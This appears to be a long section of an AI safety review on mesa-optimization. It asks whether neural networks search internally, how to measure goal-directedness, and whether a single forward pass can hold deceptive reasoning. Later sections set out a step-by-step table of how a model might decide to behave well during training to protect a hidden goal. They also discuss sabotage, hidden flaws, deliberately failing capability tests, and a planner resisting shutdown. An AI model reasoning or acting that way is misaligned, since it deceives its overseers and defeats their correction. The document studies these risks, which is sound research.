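CoinRun gives better evidence about how agents work internally. Each agent had an actor, which chose its actions, and a critic, which learned to score situations and guided the actor's training. The critic gave high scores to the end of the level whether or not the coin was there. Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall passable. The critic gave its highest score to standing just in front of the wall, but the actor ran straight through it all 114 times. An agent that chose actions to maximize the critic's score would have stopped at the wall or come back to it. Anyone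 who inferred the agent's goal from the critic's scores would have predicted the wrong behavior.

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) extended the idea beyond this kind of training and defined goals entirely by behavior. A model's behavior is consistent with a goal if we can view the model as performing some task well, whether or not it represents the goal internally. A failure counts as goal misgeneralization only if the model is also capable of the intended task in the new situation.

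In one of their examples, an agent has to visit colored spheres in the right order, and in training it can follow an expert partner. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that always took a wrong order, the agent kept following it and did far worse than an agent moving at random, even though its inputs included the penalties. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. An agent that stops working usually scores around zero in this game, so the competent agent with the wrong goal scored lower than the broken one.

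In another example, the agent collects apples and needs shields only while monsters are around. An agent trained on games of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always present, kept collecting shields in longer games after it had destroyed the monsters. Training on games of 100 steps fixed this. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced a similar problem. Such fixes are easy once someone knows what to vary, but a designer may not think of every feature that happened to stay constant in training.

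Shah and colleagues showed Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten examples of a dialogue in which the computer asks for two unknown values and then works out a sum. Given 6 + 2, which has no unknown values, Gopher still asked the user what 6 was. They describe its goal as asking at least one question before answering, though it seems equally accurate to call this a habit.

These experiments show that training with a correct reward can produce competent behavior aimed at something else. They provide less evidence about planning. Langosco and colleagues say they did not demonstrate inner optimization, and neither group examined the networks for search. Running right or following a partner seems to require almost no search, but the maze agents may have worked out routes within a single pass, since a feedforward Sokoban network appears to refine its plans from layer to layer.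 The researchers also designed most of these cases to produce the failure, so the results can't show how common it is.

### A grandmaster with one second to move

A system may combine rules and search. *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, a post from a training program for alignment researchers, compares a neural network to a chess grandmaster who has one second to choose a move. The grandmaster has no time to work through a tree of moves and relies on judgment shaped by years of slower calculation. According to the post, networks are likely to contain a stack of heuristics mixed with fragments of search.

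A search program repeats the same small procedure many times. A standard transformer would have to learn a separate copy of the procedure in every layer that used it, and the post argues that heuristics would probably make better use of the space.

The post makes some predictions that later research can test:

- The ability to plan grows gradually with the size of the model.
- Networks trained on problems that programmers solve with search, such as mazes and chess, don't rediscover the textbook algorithms.
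- A general language model uses different internal mechanisms for chess and Go, even though the same search algorithm could play both.

Leela fits the prediction about textbook algorithms. Its look-ahead seems to depend on details such as whether two moves land on the same square, and a learned preference for safety can override the result.

Finding routes on a map is an exception. The small transformers that Saparov and colleagues trained learned one general method, merging lists of connected points, and repeated it from layer to layer, even though they had to learn it again in each layer. The Sokoban network also repeats a procedure, but it is recurrent, and according to the post, its arguments would need rethinking for recurrent designs. Networks may learn clean algorithms for small, uniform problems and messier mixtures for varied ones like chess. Most of what language models do is varied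 in this way.

The evidence on gradual growth is mixed. Hanna and Ameisen found that the smallest Qwen-3 models rarely had any active features for the word they would need after "a" or "an". The models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters had far fewer of these features when they failed to write "an" than when they succeeded, while the 14-billion-parameter model had many in both cases. This looks like a gradual improvement in one mechanism. *Where's the Plan?* reports a less even pattern. In all three model families it covers, larger models contained more readable information about what they would write later, but this information affected the output only in some sizes and designs. A model's representations could therefore improve smoothly while its use of them changed suddenly.

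None of these results tests the prediction about chess and Go.

The post partly supports the depth objection. It says that long-term planning increases the danger more than any other ability, and that a model without it probably couldn't carry out a takeover. But it also says that there is probably no clear point at which a network starts to optimize, and it describes models that can plan in writing and store the results in an external memory as a greater concern.

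### Search that is hard to recognize

If networks do contain fragments of search, researchers may not recognize them. *Searching for Search* (NicholasKees and janus, 2022) describes search as narrowing a large set of possibilities down to one, and measures the narrowing in bits, each of which halves the number of possibilities.

Choosing one plan out of 1,024 takes 10 bits. If a good description of the problem leaves only 16 plans worth considering, the description supplies 6 of those bits and comparing the 16 plans supplies the other 4. Someone inspecting the system would not find a list of 1,024 candidates.

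Chess masters compress positions in a similar way. They remember positions from real games better than beginners do because they group the pieces into familiar patterns, but this advantage disappears when the pieces are arranged at random. People also search over constraints instead of complete plans. Someone planning a distant trip knows they will have to book a flight and get to the airport, almost regardless of the destination. Similarly, a chess player can look for threats that any good plan must deal with.

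A probe trained to find candidate moves could miss a search over threats. It could also mislabel what it finds, as when a probe for "king safety" detects the number of pieces on the board instead. NicholasKees and janus suggest looking for a search process with a replaceable target, since a general-purpose search has to take its target as an input. Such a target is much like the "goal slot" that Jenner doubts Leela has.

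The possibility of compressed search makes it difficult to prove that a network pursues a goal without searching. It also makes the depth objection harder to apply, because a compressed search needs fewer steps than one that works out every candidate separately. But NicholasKees and janus accept that transformers can't run algorithms that need many serial steps.

### Measuring goals from the outside

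Behavioral definitions avoid this difficulty, but Barnett's calculator is a problem for them. If every system maximizes something, saying that a system has a goal doesn't distinguish it from any other system.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, offer an answer called maximum entropy goal-directedness. It measures how much better we can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by assuming that it acts at random:

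$$\text{score} = \max_\beta \; \mathbb{E}\big[\ln p_\beta(\text{action}) - \ln p_{\text{random}}(\text{action})\big]$$

Here p_β is the probability that an imperfect pursuer of the goal would take the action. β sets how reliably it pursues the goal, from random behavior at β = 0 to perfect behavior as β grows. The average is over the actions the system actually takes.

Suppose a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor, with cheese equally likely to be at either end. The mouse can smell where the cheese is, and it goes the right way 80% of the time. The value of β that predicts this best gives a probability of 0.8 for going the right way, compared with 0.5 for random movement. The score is

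$$0.8 \ln\frac{0.8}{0.5} + 0.2 \ln\frac{0.2}{0.5} \approx 0.19$$

MacDermott and colleagues measure goals over outcomes, such as whether a mouse gets the cheese, and leave out the actions themselves. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores ln 2, or about 0.69, while a mouse that moves at random scores zero. A mouse that always goes left also scores zero, because it finds the cheese only half the time. If "going left" counted as a goal, that mouse would score 0.69.

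The result depends on which outcomes the observer chooses. A system may look aimless because nobody thought to measure what it pursues, and its score may change in a new environment. The measure also doesn't show whether a system searches. A mouse that follows two rules, "go left if the smell comes from the left" and "go right if it comes from the right", could score 0.69, the same as a mouse that imagines both trips and compares them. On this definition, a system can pursue a goal without searching.

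Langosco and colleagues compared the goal hypothesis with a simple rule that responds only to what is directly in front of the agent, which is a stronger alternative than chance. They used scripted paths on a 20×20 grid. A path to the goal's former location was about 8 million times as likely under the hypothesis that the agent was heading for some square as under the simple rule. A path that imitated a memorized route that had broken down fit the simple rule better. But a richer set of rules, with a direction for every square, would have predicted the path to the goal's former location just as well as the goal hypothesis did.

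### Tests on language models

A model can fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two:

$$\text{goal-directedness} = \frac{\text{actual result} - \text{random result}}{\text{result with full use of abilities} - \text{random result}}$$

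In one task, a model has to measure blocks with an unreliable ruler and then build the tallest tower it can from two of them. Suppose random choices give an average tower of 15 cm, and the model could average 17 cm if it measured as carefully as it can. If it actually averages 16 cm, its score is 0.5, because it achieves half of the improvement over random choices that it is capable of.

Most of the eight models tested fell short of full goal-directedness on at least some tasks. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure the blocks again, then went ahead with one measurement of each. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat. The models are old, all from early 2025 or before. The tests also cover only goals that the user gives in the prompt, so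 a low score doesn't rule out strong pursuit of some other goal.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied both the behavior and the internals of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They asked the model to walk to a goal square on a grid. In levels with a key but no door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. Of its few wasted moves, 75% went towards the key. They suspect that the model had learned from its training data that keys matter in games. If so, a learned association was competing with the goal in the prompt.

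They also trained probes to decode a map of the grid from the model's activations. The maps were blurry, but on average 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. Many apparent lapses in pursuing the goal may therefore have been errors about where things were.

Another probe correctly predicted the model's next move 42% of the time before the model reasoned in writing and 66% of the time afterward. Before the reasoning, it predicted all of the next five moves correctly in 7% of cases, compared with 0.1% for guessing. This is faint evidence of a multi-step plan. When Arghal and colleagues altered activations in a single layer, the model's choices didn't change, so they haven't shown that the model acts on these maps and plans.

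### What search would add

If heuristics can be enough for pursuing a goal, search matters for how well and how persistently a system pursues it. Hubinger and colleagues expected search to make a system coherent, meaning that all its actions would serve the same objective. The lander is coherent in pursuing red ground, but a large collection of heuristics might conflict, as when a model leaves its route for a useless key.

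Systems that think for longer don't automatically become more coherent. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked models the same questions many times and split their errors into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

A model's error is all bias if it gives the same wrong answer every time, and variance makes up more of the error if its wrong answers keep changing. Across several frontier models, variance made up a larger share when the models reasoned for longer, even among attempts at the same question. Larger models were more consistent in their errors on easy questions but not on the hardest ones. Among transformers trained to imitate an optimizer step by step, larger ones made smaller errors, but variance came to make up most of the error that remained.

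Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This is some evidence against assuming that more serial computation brings coherence. But written reasoning differs from search, and a model may answer hard science questions inconsistently yet have quite stable preferences about other things. Combining several attempts reduced the inconsistency, and a search that compares several candidate plans might have a similar effect.

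Search can also find new ways to reach a goal. Shah and colleagues imagine a programming assistant whose goal is to get people to click the "merge" button, which accepts its code. For a long time, the best way to get clicks is to write good code. As the assistant learns more about the world, it works out that it could steal money and bribe people to click. Shah and colleagues think this exact story is unlikely, but it shows how search differs from following learned rules. Training never rewarded bribery, so no learned rule would lead directly to it. A system that scored actions by their predicted results could still choose it. Heuristics might conceivably combine to produce an equally new plan, but the lander's three rules could not.

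A system that searches can also respond better to obstacles. Everitt and colleagues asked models to build a tower of 15 blocks, which fell when it reached a certain height. The models with higher goal-directedness scores were generally more willing to rebuild it, except for the Gemini models. But rebuilding the tower needs only the rule "if it falls, start again". Search helps more when trying again doesn't work and the system needs another route, as when the Sokoban network erases a blocked path and replaces it.

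For safety, the most important obstacle is a person trying to stop the system. The lander has no rule about being switched off, so it wouldn't try to prevent that. A planner with the same goal could predict that being switched off would keep it from reaching the red ground, and could look for a way to prevent the shutdown. Limiting search makes this kind of resistance less likely, but it doesn't keep the lander out of the crater.

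## Does a shallow system stay competent in new situations?

The lander that steers into a red crater can't do much other harm, because it can only land. A system with the wrong goal would be far more dangerous if it kept succeeding in situations its training never covered, such as when people try to stop it. Stored heuristics and evaluations may fail there, and a forward pass with few serial steps can't work out much to replace them. This is the best defense of the depth objection. On this view, a shallow system can have the wrong goal, but it will probably fail in the new situations where success would be most dangerous.

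### Dividing the work between training and run time

Hubinger and colleagues have a simple model of when training should leave optimization to the trained network. They measure optimization in bits, so picking the best of 32 options takes five. The model has four quantities:

- **N** is the number of different situations in the environment, each of which needs a completely different policy.
- **P** is the total optimization that the training process applies. It is roughly proportional to the number of training steps.
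- **x** is the optimization that the trained network itself applies, at run time, to the situation it is in.
- **f(x)** is the optimization that training must spend to produce a network capable of x.

After paying for the network's search ability, training has P − f(x) left for tuning heuristics, and it has to divide this among all N situations. The network can apply all of its own search to the one situation in front of it. The total for each situation is therefore

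$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

Hubinger and colleagues assume that training picks the x that maximizes this total while keeping f(x) at or below P.

Suppose P = 1,000 and f(x) = 20x, so each bit of run-time search takes 20 bits of training. Suppose also that the network is too shallow for x to exceed 5. Search at this limit takes 100 bits and leaves 900 for heuristics. Without a depth limit, training could use all 1,000 bits on search and reach x = 50.

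| Situations (N) | Heuristics alone (x = 0) | Search up to the depth limit (x = 5) | All training spent on search (x = 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 95 | 50 |
| 100 | 10 | 14 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 5.9 | 50 |

Search helps when there are more than 20 situations, because each bit of search then takes away less than one bit of heuristics per situation. The depth limit doesn't change this threshold, so training still favors run-time search in a varied world, but the search can't achieve much. As the number of situations grows, the shallow network's total falls towards 5 bits, while the total for a network that puts everything into search stays at 50 bits.

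More training can make up for the limit, but the amount needed is large. Suppose that success takes 20 bits in each of 1,000 situations, which means finding roughly one plan in a million. A network without the limit needs 400 bits of training, all spent on search. The shallow network needs 100 bits for search and 15 bits of heuristics for every situation, or 15,100 bits of training in total.

Hubinger and colleagues use plants as an example. Evolution had to tune plants for a huge range of circumstances, so their policies stayed simple, while animals with nervous systems could work out what to do on the spot. Hubinger and colleagues also suggest that developers could make inner optimizers less likely by training many narrow systems instead of one general one, which would lower N for each system.

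They call this a toy model and list several of its weaknesses. It is unclear how finely to divide an environment into situations, and f(x) probably depends somewhat on the environment. They add in a footnote that limited computing power caps x. The depth objection is in effect that this cap is very low.

### When situations have something in common

The model's most important assumption, that every situation needs a completely different policy, is badly wrong in chess. Chess has vastly more positions than any training run could cover, so if each position needed its own policy, the heuristics would contribute almost nothing and a network without search would play close to randomly, which it does not.

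In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues named chess, Go and shogi as games for which stored heuristics don't scale. They thought a network that played chess well without a built-in search program would plausibly have to learn a kind of tree search. Leela's 15-layer policy network now plays at grandmaster level with some look-ahead, but it apparently relies heavily on patterns that apply to many positions at once.

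We can add this to the model by letting a share s of the tuning help in every situation, while training divides the rest as before:

$$\big(P - f(x)\big)\left(s + \frac{1-s}{N}\right) + x$$

Setting s to zero gives the original formula, in which heuristics alone supply 1 bit across 1,000 situations and heuristics with five bits of search supply 5.9. Setting s to 2% raises these totals to 21 and 23.9. They fall only to 20 and 23 as the number of situations grows without limit, so the depth limit no longer determines how competent the network can be in a very diverse world.

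Sharing also reduces the advantage of search. If s is 10%, heuristics alone supply at least 100 bits however varied the world is, and giving up some heuristics for five bits of search lowers the total. In this example, search never raises the total once s reaches 5%. A shallow network could then be competent in a wide range of situations without being an inner optimizer.

Nobody knows how large this share is for the tasks that worry safety researchers. A shared heuristic can also do harm. For example, the lander applies its rule that red ground is good on every planet, including those with red craters. A short search doesn't necessarily help, because it can favor options that the evaluation overrates. MuZero's search did this when its policy wasn't guiding it.

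Leela solved about half of the composed chess problems, which look unlike ordinary games. This suggests that competence can decline gradually instead of disappearing all at once. But that success rate would be poor for a system that had to get every step of a long plan right.

### Beyond the training data

Beren Millidge, who wrote Conjecture's post on direct and amortized optimization, expects the two to behave very differently in new situations. In one commenter's example, both pursue the same target, a high score from a program that rates a chatbot's answers. With direct optimization, the chatbot writes a thousand answers to each question and sends the one with the highest score. With amortized optimization, the developer trains the chatbot until its first answer usually scores well.

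Millidge argues that with unlimited computing power, a direct optimizer would find the best possible answer, while an amortized optimizer could at best learn a perfect model of the answers in its training data. A chess program that searches needs only the rules and enough time, while an amortized player needs millions of games to learn from.

In another of Millidge's examples, someone asks a language model trained on the internet of 2022 for a textbook from 2100 on how to align AI. No such book was in the data, so a better model would only get better at writing what people in 2022 would have guessed the book might contain.

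Millidge concludes that amortized systems are probably much safer than direct optimizers. They should mostly stay close to their earlier behavior in new situations, improve predictably with size and rarely gain abilities suddenly. A direct optimizer with enough computing power can do things arbitrarily far from anything it did before. If Millidge is right and a forward pass is too shallow for powerful direct optimization, these two claims provide much of the support the depth objection needs.

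Several commenters disagreed. One pointed out that almost anything can count as modeling a distribution. If we had a dataset that showed how a superintelligent system would solve alignment, a model could learn the solution by imitation. We therefore know little about what an amortized system can do until we know what is in its data.

An agent that learns by trial and error produces its own data. With more computing power, it usually gathers more experience, and while exploring it may find the same harmful strategies that a direct optimizer would have found. Removing those strategies from the data could be as hard as removing them from a search. This seems the strongest objection, because frontier models now learn partly from their own attempts, whereas the textbook example concerns a model that only imitates existing text.

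Another commenter questioned whether anyone could predict an amortized system's behavior in new situations. Scaling laws describe how a model's errors shrink with more data and computing power, but researchers measure those errors on data similar to what the model trained on. No one can list all the unfamiliar situations a model might meet, so it is hard to predict how its errors there will change. Staying close to earlier behavior may also be unsafe, since CoinRun agents kept running competently to the right after the coin had moved.

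### Do realistic tasks need search?

Millidge describes research suggesting that people use both kinds of optimization. They act mostly out of habit when a task is familiar or they are distracted, and plan when it is new and difficult. If this is the right way to divide the work, a system without search should do worst in new situations.

Rohin Shah has argued that heuristics alone can reach any level of performance on realistic tasks. In the discussion that followed, someone proposed a game as a counterexample. Two players take turns adding the letter A or B to a string. After each turn, a scrambling function called SHA-256 replaces the string with one that has no recognizable relation to it. The first player wins if the string after ten turns begins with a 1 in binary. There are only 1,024 ways to play, but a player can't use patterns to pick good moves and has to try them out. If the game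 starts from a random string, memorizing the results doesn't help much either.

Shah agreed that heuristics would fail here but didn't think the task was realistic, while admitting to having no definition of "realistic". The game shows that some problems have no pattern that a heuristic could use, but it doesn't show how common they are outside cryptography.

Wei Dai, who has long written about AI safety, suggested that machine learning itself is a realistic task that needs search. Shah replied that people and networks trained to learn both learn reasonably well without searching, and that following a gradient isn't search. Shah counted learning by trial and error from rare rewards as search, but doubted that it would get very far on its own.

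Dai then described watching a child play logic puzzles. At first the child tried moves almost at random and backed out of dead ends. With practice, the child recognized solutions earlier, sometimes at first glance. When the puzzles became harder or changed in kind, the child went back to trial and error. Shah accepted that simulating moves in a game with known rules is search, but said that people usually lack such a good model of their situation.

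The child's heuristics worked until the puzzles changed, which fits the defense of the depth objection. But the child tried moves on the physical board, one after another. A model could also recover from a failed heuristic by trying something and observing the result, without fitting the whole search into one forward pass.

In a later exchange, Shah argued that even a system that does search would depend mostly on its heuristics. A system limited to 10^15 operations can't compare 10^100 plans. It might compare ten or a million, but most of the work is in choosing which plans to compare. Suppose the quality of the plans follows a bell curve and the system can score them perfectly. The best of ten plans will be about 1.5 standard deviations above average, and the best of a million about 4.9. Comparing 100,000 times as many plans therefore improves the result by about 3.4 standard deviations,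 and a better way of generating plans could improve it as much.

### Does training favor search?

Hubinger and colleagues also argue that training favors search because search is compact. A general procedure for solving mazes takes up less space than a list of every turn in a long maze. If training favors short descriptions, it might produce a general maze solver even if the system trains on only one maze.

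Ivan Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, objects that this ignores how much computation the procedure takes. The shortest description of how to sort a list may be to shuffle it until it is in order, but for ten items this takes an average of about 3.6 million shuffles. Human programmers often prefer short programs because their time costs more than the computer's. Gradient descent instead looks for the weights that give the best results in a network with a fixed number of layers and a fixed amount of memory. Using part of that network to compare candidates leaves less of it for storing a better policy.

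Vendrov uses "search" to mean evaluating a number of candidates and returning the best one. A thermostat compares the temperature with a target and acts on the difference, but it doesn't search in this sense. Vendrov accepts that training might produce thermostat-like control, possibly in several layers. Vendrov also allows for exceptions in domains such as random mazes, which have few shortcuts to learn. The small transformers that learned to find routes fit this exception well.

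Vendrov thought evolution was a poor comparison for gradient descent because evolution has to fit the instructions for building a brain into a genome, which favors compact procedures. Gradient descent, he thought, has no similar bottleneck. One commenter doubted that the genome mattered so much, and thought that bundles of heuristics could not have built steam engines without generations of trial and error. Vendrov gave more of the credit to culture, which lets people accumulate knowledge that no individual could work out.

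John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, replied in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022) that efficient search rarely consists of listing complete plans. For example, someone planning a grocery trip first looks for a free hour, then picks a store near where they will be, without ever comparing whole trips. Wentworth defines general-purpose search as a process that takes any of a wide range of goals and returns a plan for it.

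One of Wentworth's two arguments is that some heuristics are general. A system can produce a heuristic by temporarily ignoring some of a problem's constraints. In a maze, ignoring the walls leaves a straight line to the exit, and the length of that line helps decide which corridor to try first. The same measure works for almost any start and finish. Wentworth thinks this is typical, because heuristics depend much more on the environment than on the goal. For example, a person with little free time should look for a gap in their schedule first, whether they are planning a meeting or a vacation.

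The other argument is that **search is recursive**. To find a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, a planner can first look for routes to Sacramento or San Francisco, using the same procedure with a different destination. A procedure that accepts any goal can solve all these smaller problems, and storing it once takes less space than storing a separate procedure for each.

Vendrov largely accepted the first argument, and became substantially more inclined to expect inner search despite the computation it requires. The argument also bears on the N, P and x model, whose assumption of completely different policies rules out heuristics that work for many goals. A shallow network with such heuristics would need fewer search steps in an unfamiliar situation, as long as the environment still worked the same way.

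Vendrov accepted the second argument only for recurrent networks, because a standard transformer would need a separate copy of the procedure in each layer that used it. Vendrov thought recurrent designs might return, and looped transformers now make the argument more relevant.

Wentworth and Vendrov still disagreed about whether training favors compact policies. Wentworth argued that a policy needing fewer parameters leaves the others free to vary, so more settings of the weights produce it and training is more likely to find it. Vendrov thought that training favors small weights, which is different from favoring short descriptions. Lucius Bushnaq, another commenter, had preliminary mathematics suggesting that the two preferences might be nearly equivalent, and Vendrov said that this would be decisive if true.

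Thane Ruthenis added an argument that doesn't depend on compactness. An agent in the real world often faces problems unlike any it has met before, so memorized answers aren't enough. If failure has serious consequences, such an environment directly rewards the ability to solve new problems. Ruthenis thinks machine learning already does something similar by not repeating training examples. This argument's strength depends on how new the examples are, because new examples that resemble old ones reward good heuristics just as much.

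Vendrov and Wentworth's arguments concern what training tends to produce, and neither measured it. The route-finding, Sokoban and chess networks give mixed evidence.

### Would the fastest solution ever be an inner optimizer?

A depth limit is different from a time penalty, which lowers a network's score for every step it uses. The time penalty doesn't count work done during training, so it favors heuristics that training computes in advance and stores. In the earlier example, search was worthwhile with more than 20 situations. If developers subtracted 0.8 from the total for every bit of run-time search, each bit would add only 0.2, and the threshold would rise from 20 situations to 100.

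Hubinger and colleagues take this to its extreme by conjecturing that neither the smallest nor the shallowest circuit that solves a problem can be an inner optimizer. The idea comes from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who asked in *Open question* whether the smallest circuit for a task could contain a "daemon", an older term for roughly the same thing. He suspected it could not, because if a circuit predicts well only after reasoning that good predictions will serve some other goal, a smaller circuit could skip that reasoning and simply predict well. But he saw no easy way to prove this, since the reasoning might be so tangled with the rest of the circuit that no efficient procedure could remove it.

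Dai replied with an example from evolution. Suppose a circuit has to be as good as humans at passing on its genes. Working out every action from that goal would take a lot of computation, so a small circuit would do better to pursue food and friends directly. It would keep pursuing them in a new environment where they no longer helped. Christiano agreed and limited the conjecture to circuits that perform the task as a means to something else. A time penalty may therefore discourage deceptive alignment while encouraging simple substitute goals such as "reach something red".

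Hubinger (2019), in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, challenged even the limited version. The argument is conditional:

1. Suppose there are tasks for which the fastest method is to learn. Given some labeled pictures and a new one to classify, for example, the fastest circuit trains a small model on the labeled pictures and then runs it.
2. Suppose that for at least one of these tasks, the learning produces a model that behaves deceptively.
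3. Combine all the tasks into one, which begins by drawing a task at random. The smallest circuit that does well enough on the combined task uses the same learning procedure.
4. When the bad task comes up, the circuit finds and runs the deceptive model.

The outer circuit is under pressure to be small, but the models it finds are not. The quickest way to find a model that works may be to look for a simple one, and simple models may be deceptive even if the fastest models are not.

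A commenter asked why the fastest circuit would learn anything when it could have the finished policies built in. Hubinger answered that a table of policies grows with every task added to the set, while a learning procedure stays the same size. The commenter accepted this for an unlimited set of tasks, but still expected a combination of good heuristics to be faster than learning. Another commenter pointed out that the proof never uses the meaning of "deceptive", so it would work for any other property. The proof therefore shows that one open question is equivalent to another, and its conclusion depends mostly on the two assumptions at the start. A later commenter on Christiano's post nevertheless called it a "reasonably convincing negative answer".

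Hubinger's answer about tables works for the smallest circuit but not for the shallowest, because a lookup table is shallow despite its enormous size. The conjecture about the shallowest circuit therefore holds up better against this argument, but it is less informative about real networks, which can't be astronomically large.

Real networks aren't minimal circuits in either sense. Gradient descent normally works with a fixed number of layers and doesn't penalize a network for using them. If a network has 100 layers, a search that uses all of them is at no disadvantage because of its depth compared with a heuristic that uses ten, except that the heuristic leaves the other 90 free for other computation.

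## How many steps does deception need, and must they fit in one pass?

Gradient descent doesn't penalize a network for using its layers, so a model could use some of them to reason about how to deceive its trainers, but the reasoning would have to fit in the layers it has. In the comments on a short post by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, a skeptic argued that a language model's forward pass is too shallow to work out a deceptive plan, and others disagreed.

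### A pass that can't multiply

The skeptic's main example was multiplication. Longer numbers take more additions to multiply, but a transformer has a fixed number of layers, so no transformer can multiply arbitrarily long numbers in one pass. The skeptic suggested asking GPT-4 to multiply two five-digit numbers without a calculator. For the same reason, the skeptic added, a transformer can't do division or run arbitrary programs with loops in one pass.

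To choose a word such as "purple", a deceptive model would have to reason that if it seems trustworthy it can seize power later, that power would let it do what it wants, and that it should therefore write "purple". The skeptic doubted that a pass too shallow for multiplication could do this reasoning. Training also rewards multiplication much more directly than it rewards this reasoning, because multiplication helps a model predict text that contains arithmetic.

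The argument about additions wrongly equates the number of operations with the number that must happen one after another. Multiplying 47 by 86 takes four small products: 7 × 6 = 42, 4 × 6 = 24, 7 × 8 = 56 and 4 × 8 = 32. None of them depends on another, so a network can compute all four at once. Adding them by column gives 42 ones, 80 tens and 32 hundreds, or 4,042. People carry from right to left, one digit at a time, but standard circuits can work out all the carries in a number of rounds that grows only logarithmically with the number of digits. Multiplying two five-digit numbers takes 25 small products instead of four, but only a few more rounds. Any fixed network will fail once the numbers are long enough, but depth alone shouldn't stop a network with dozens of layers from multiplying five-digit numbers.

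In practice, language models still fail at multi-digit multiplication, as Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can’t Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, point out. They took apart a transformer that had learned it through implicit chain of thought, a training method that starts with written intermediate steps and gradually removes them. Its activations showed that it kept track of how the answer depends on digits far apart in the input. An article about the research, the University of Chicago's *Why Can't Powerful LLMs Learn Multiplication?*, describes another solution, an extra training score designed for this one task. It concludes that better training techniques can overcome obstacles that scaling alone can't. (This still isn't multiplication in a single pass, since a model that writes its answer digit by digit runs a new pass for each digit.)

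So the difficulty seems to lie in what training finds, which suggests a better argument for the skeptic. If training misses a useful algorithm that fits into the layers, it seems even less likely to find deception, which rarely helps predict text.

Multiplication may be hard to learn because it gives little partial credit. A middle digit of the answer depends on many digits of the input, so a network that gets half of the small products right will usually still get that digit wrong. The route-finding task in *The Depth Ceiling* was hard to learn for a similar reason. The parts of deception, however, are useful separately. To predict ordinary text, a model needs to know what different people want, what they know, and how they behave when someone is watching. Training can therefore teach these parts even if it never rewards deception itself, though a model that has all of them won't necessarily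 combine them.

### Counting the steps

The main reply to the skeptic was that deceptive reasoning has very little serial depth. The commenter who made it counted about six steps in the skeptic's own example, and was fairly sure that GPT-4 already did reasoning of this complexity in one pass. The commenter didn't list the steps, but for a model in training they could be as follows:

| Step | What it depends on | How a pass could get it |
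|---|---|---|
| 1. The model's goal is X. | Nothing earlier | Recalled from the weights |
| 2. This is training. | The input | Computed, in parallel with steps 1 and 3 |
| 3. Training changes models that score badly. | Nothing earlier | Recalled from the weights |
| 4. A changed model would be less likely to bring about X. | Steps 1 and 3 | Computed after them, or recalled if the model has stored it |
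| 5. Doing the task well for now protects X. | Steps 2 and 4 | Computed after them |
| 6. The task calls for "purple", so the output is "purple". | Step 5 and the answer to the task | The answer in parallel with steps 1 to 5, the choice after them |

The longest chain has only four rounds, because steps 1, 2 and 3 can happen at the same time. Computing the answer to the task doesn't count as extra work for deception, since an honest model has to do it too. Each round probably takes several layers, and recognizing training from subtle clues could take many, but a network with a hundred layers seems to have enough. In informal tests, GPT-6 Astra could link four or five facts without writing anything down. That suggests a frontier model can complete a chain of this length, although linking facts about rivers and capitals is different from reasoning about its own training.

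Even a short chain can be unreliable. A model that gets each of the six steps right 90% of the time, with independent errors, gets all six right only 53% of the time. If it had to repeat the reasoning for every token, it would often fail to reach the conclusion, and its trainers might notice.

The table also covers only the decision to behave well for now. Active sabotage, such as hiding flaws in code or deliberately failing a test of dangerous abilities, takes more work because the model has to carry it out, check whether anyone will catch it, prepare excuses and keep its story consistent under questioning. Much of this depends on the situation, so the model can't simply recall it. The step count is therefore good evidence that a shallow pass could contain the decision to wait, but much weaker evidence that it could contain a complicated plot.

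The same commenter asked how language models can predict the words of a deceiver if they don't have enough layers for deceptive reasoning. Suppose a character in a story has hidden a stolen ring in a teapot, and the owner asks for some tea. To continue the story well, a model has to account for what the thief knows, what the owner doesn't, and what the thief wants the owner to believe. If the model has the thief offer coffee instead, it has done much of the reasoning in the table on a character's behalf, without writing it down.

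This is a reasonable argument about capacity, but a familiar story doesn't test it well. Fictional thieves often change the subject, so a model could predict the thief's line from a stored pattern. Even in an unfamiliar story, the model may have done some of the reasoning while processing the earlier sentences. And predicting that a character will deceive someone doesn't mean the model has a goal of its own to protect.

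### Machinery that training doesn't use

The skeptic also compared language models with networks that mark out the objects in an image. In some sense, such a network learns that people, dogs and machines exist, but nobody expects it to plot inside a forward pass. The commenter replied that image networks lack the relevant abilities and goals, which are likely to appear first in systems trained to act as agents. An image network that did well on tests for dangerous capabilities would be a reason to worry.

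The skeptic also argued that the training data explain why a network's weights are as they are. A transformer trained on Wikipedia or scientific papers, for example, stores material from them. On this view, a deceptive model would need complex machinery that stays mostly hidden during training and becomes active once the model detects that training is over. The skeptic bet that no such machinery would appear, because nothing in the data would produce it.

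The commenter gave two answers. The first was that any behavior that appears only in some situations depends on machinery that is inactive in others, so every prediction that a model will act differently after training involves such machinery. The second was that the machinery in question would be active throughout training, because it is the part of the network that chooses actions by how well they serve a goal. It produces good behavior during training, when that serves the goal, and bad behavior later, when the model can get away with it.

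The CoinRun agents, which kept running to the right after the coin had moved, are a simple case of machinery that stays in use. But a deceptive model also has to detect whether it is in training and use that to choose what to do. Training has to build this ability too, and it is hard to see what in plain text prediction would do so. Learning by trial and error is more likely to build it, because the action that earns the most reward can depend on who is checking.

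The commenter also said that the hypothesis has stricter conditions than the skeptic had suggested. Besides being large and knowing that the world exists, a model probably needs goals and an understanding of its own situation.

### Storing the conclusion

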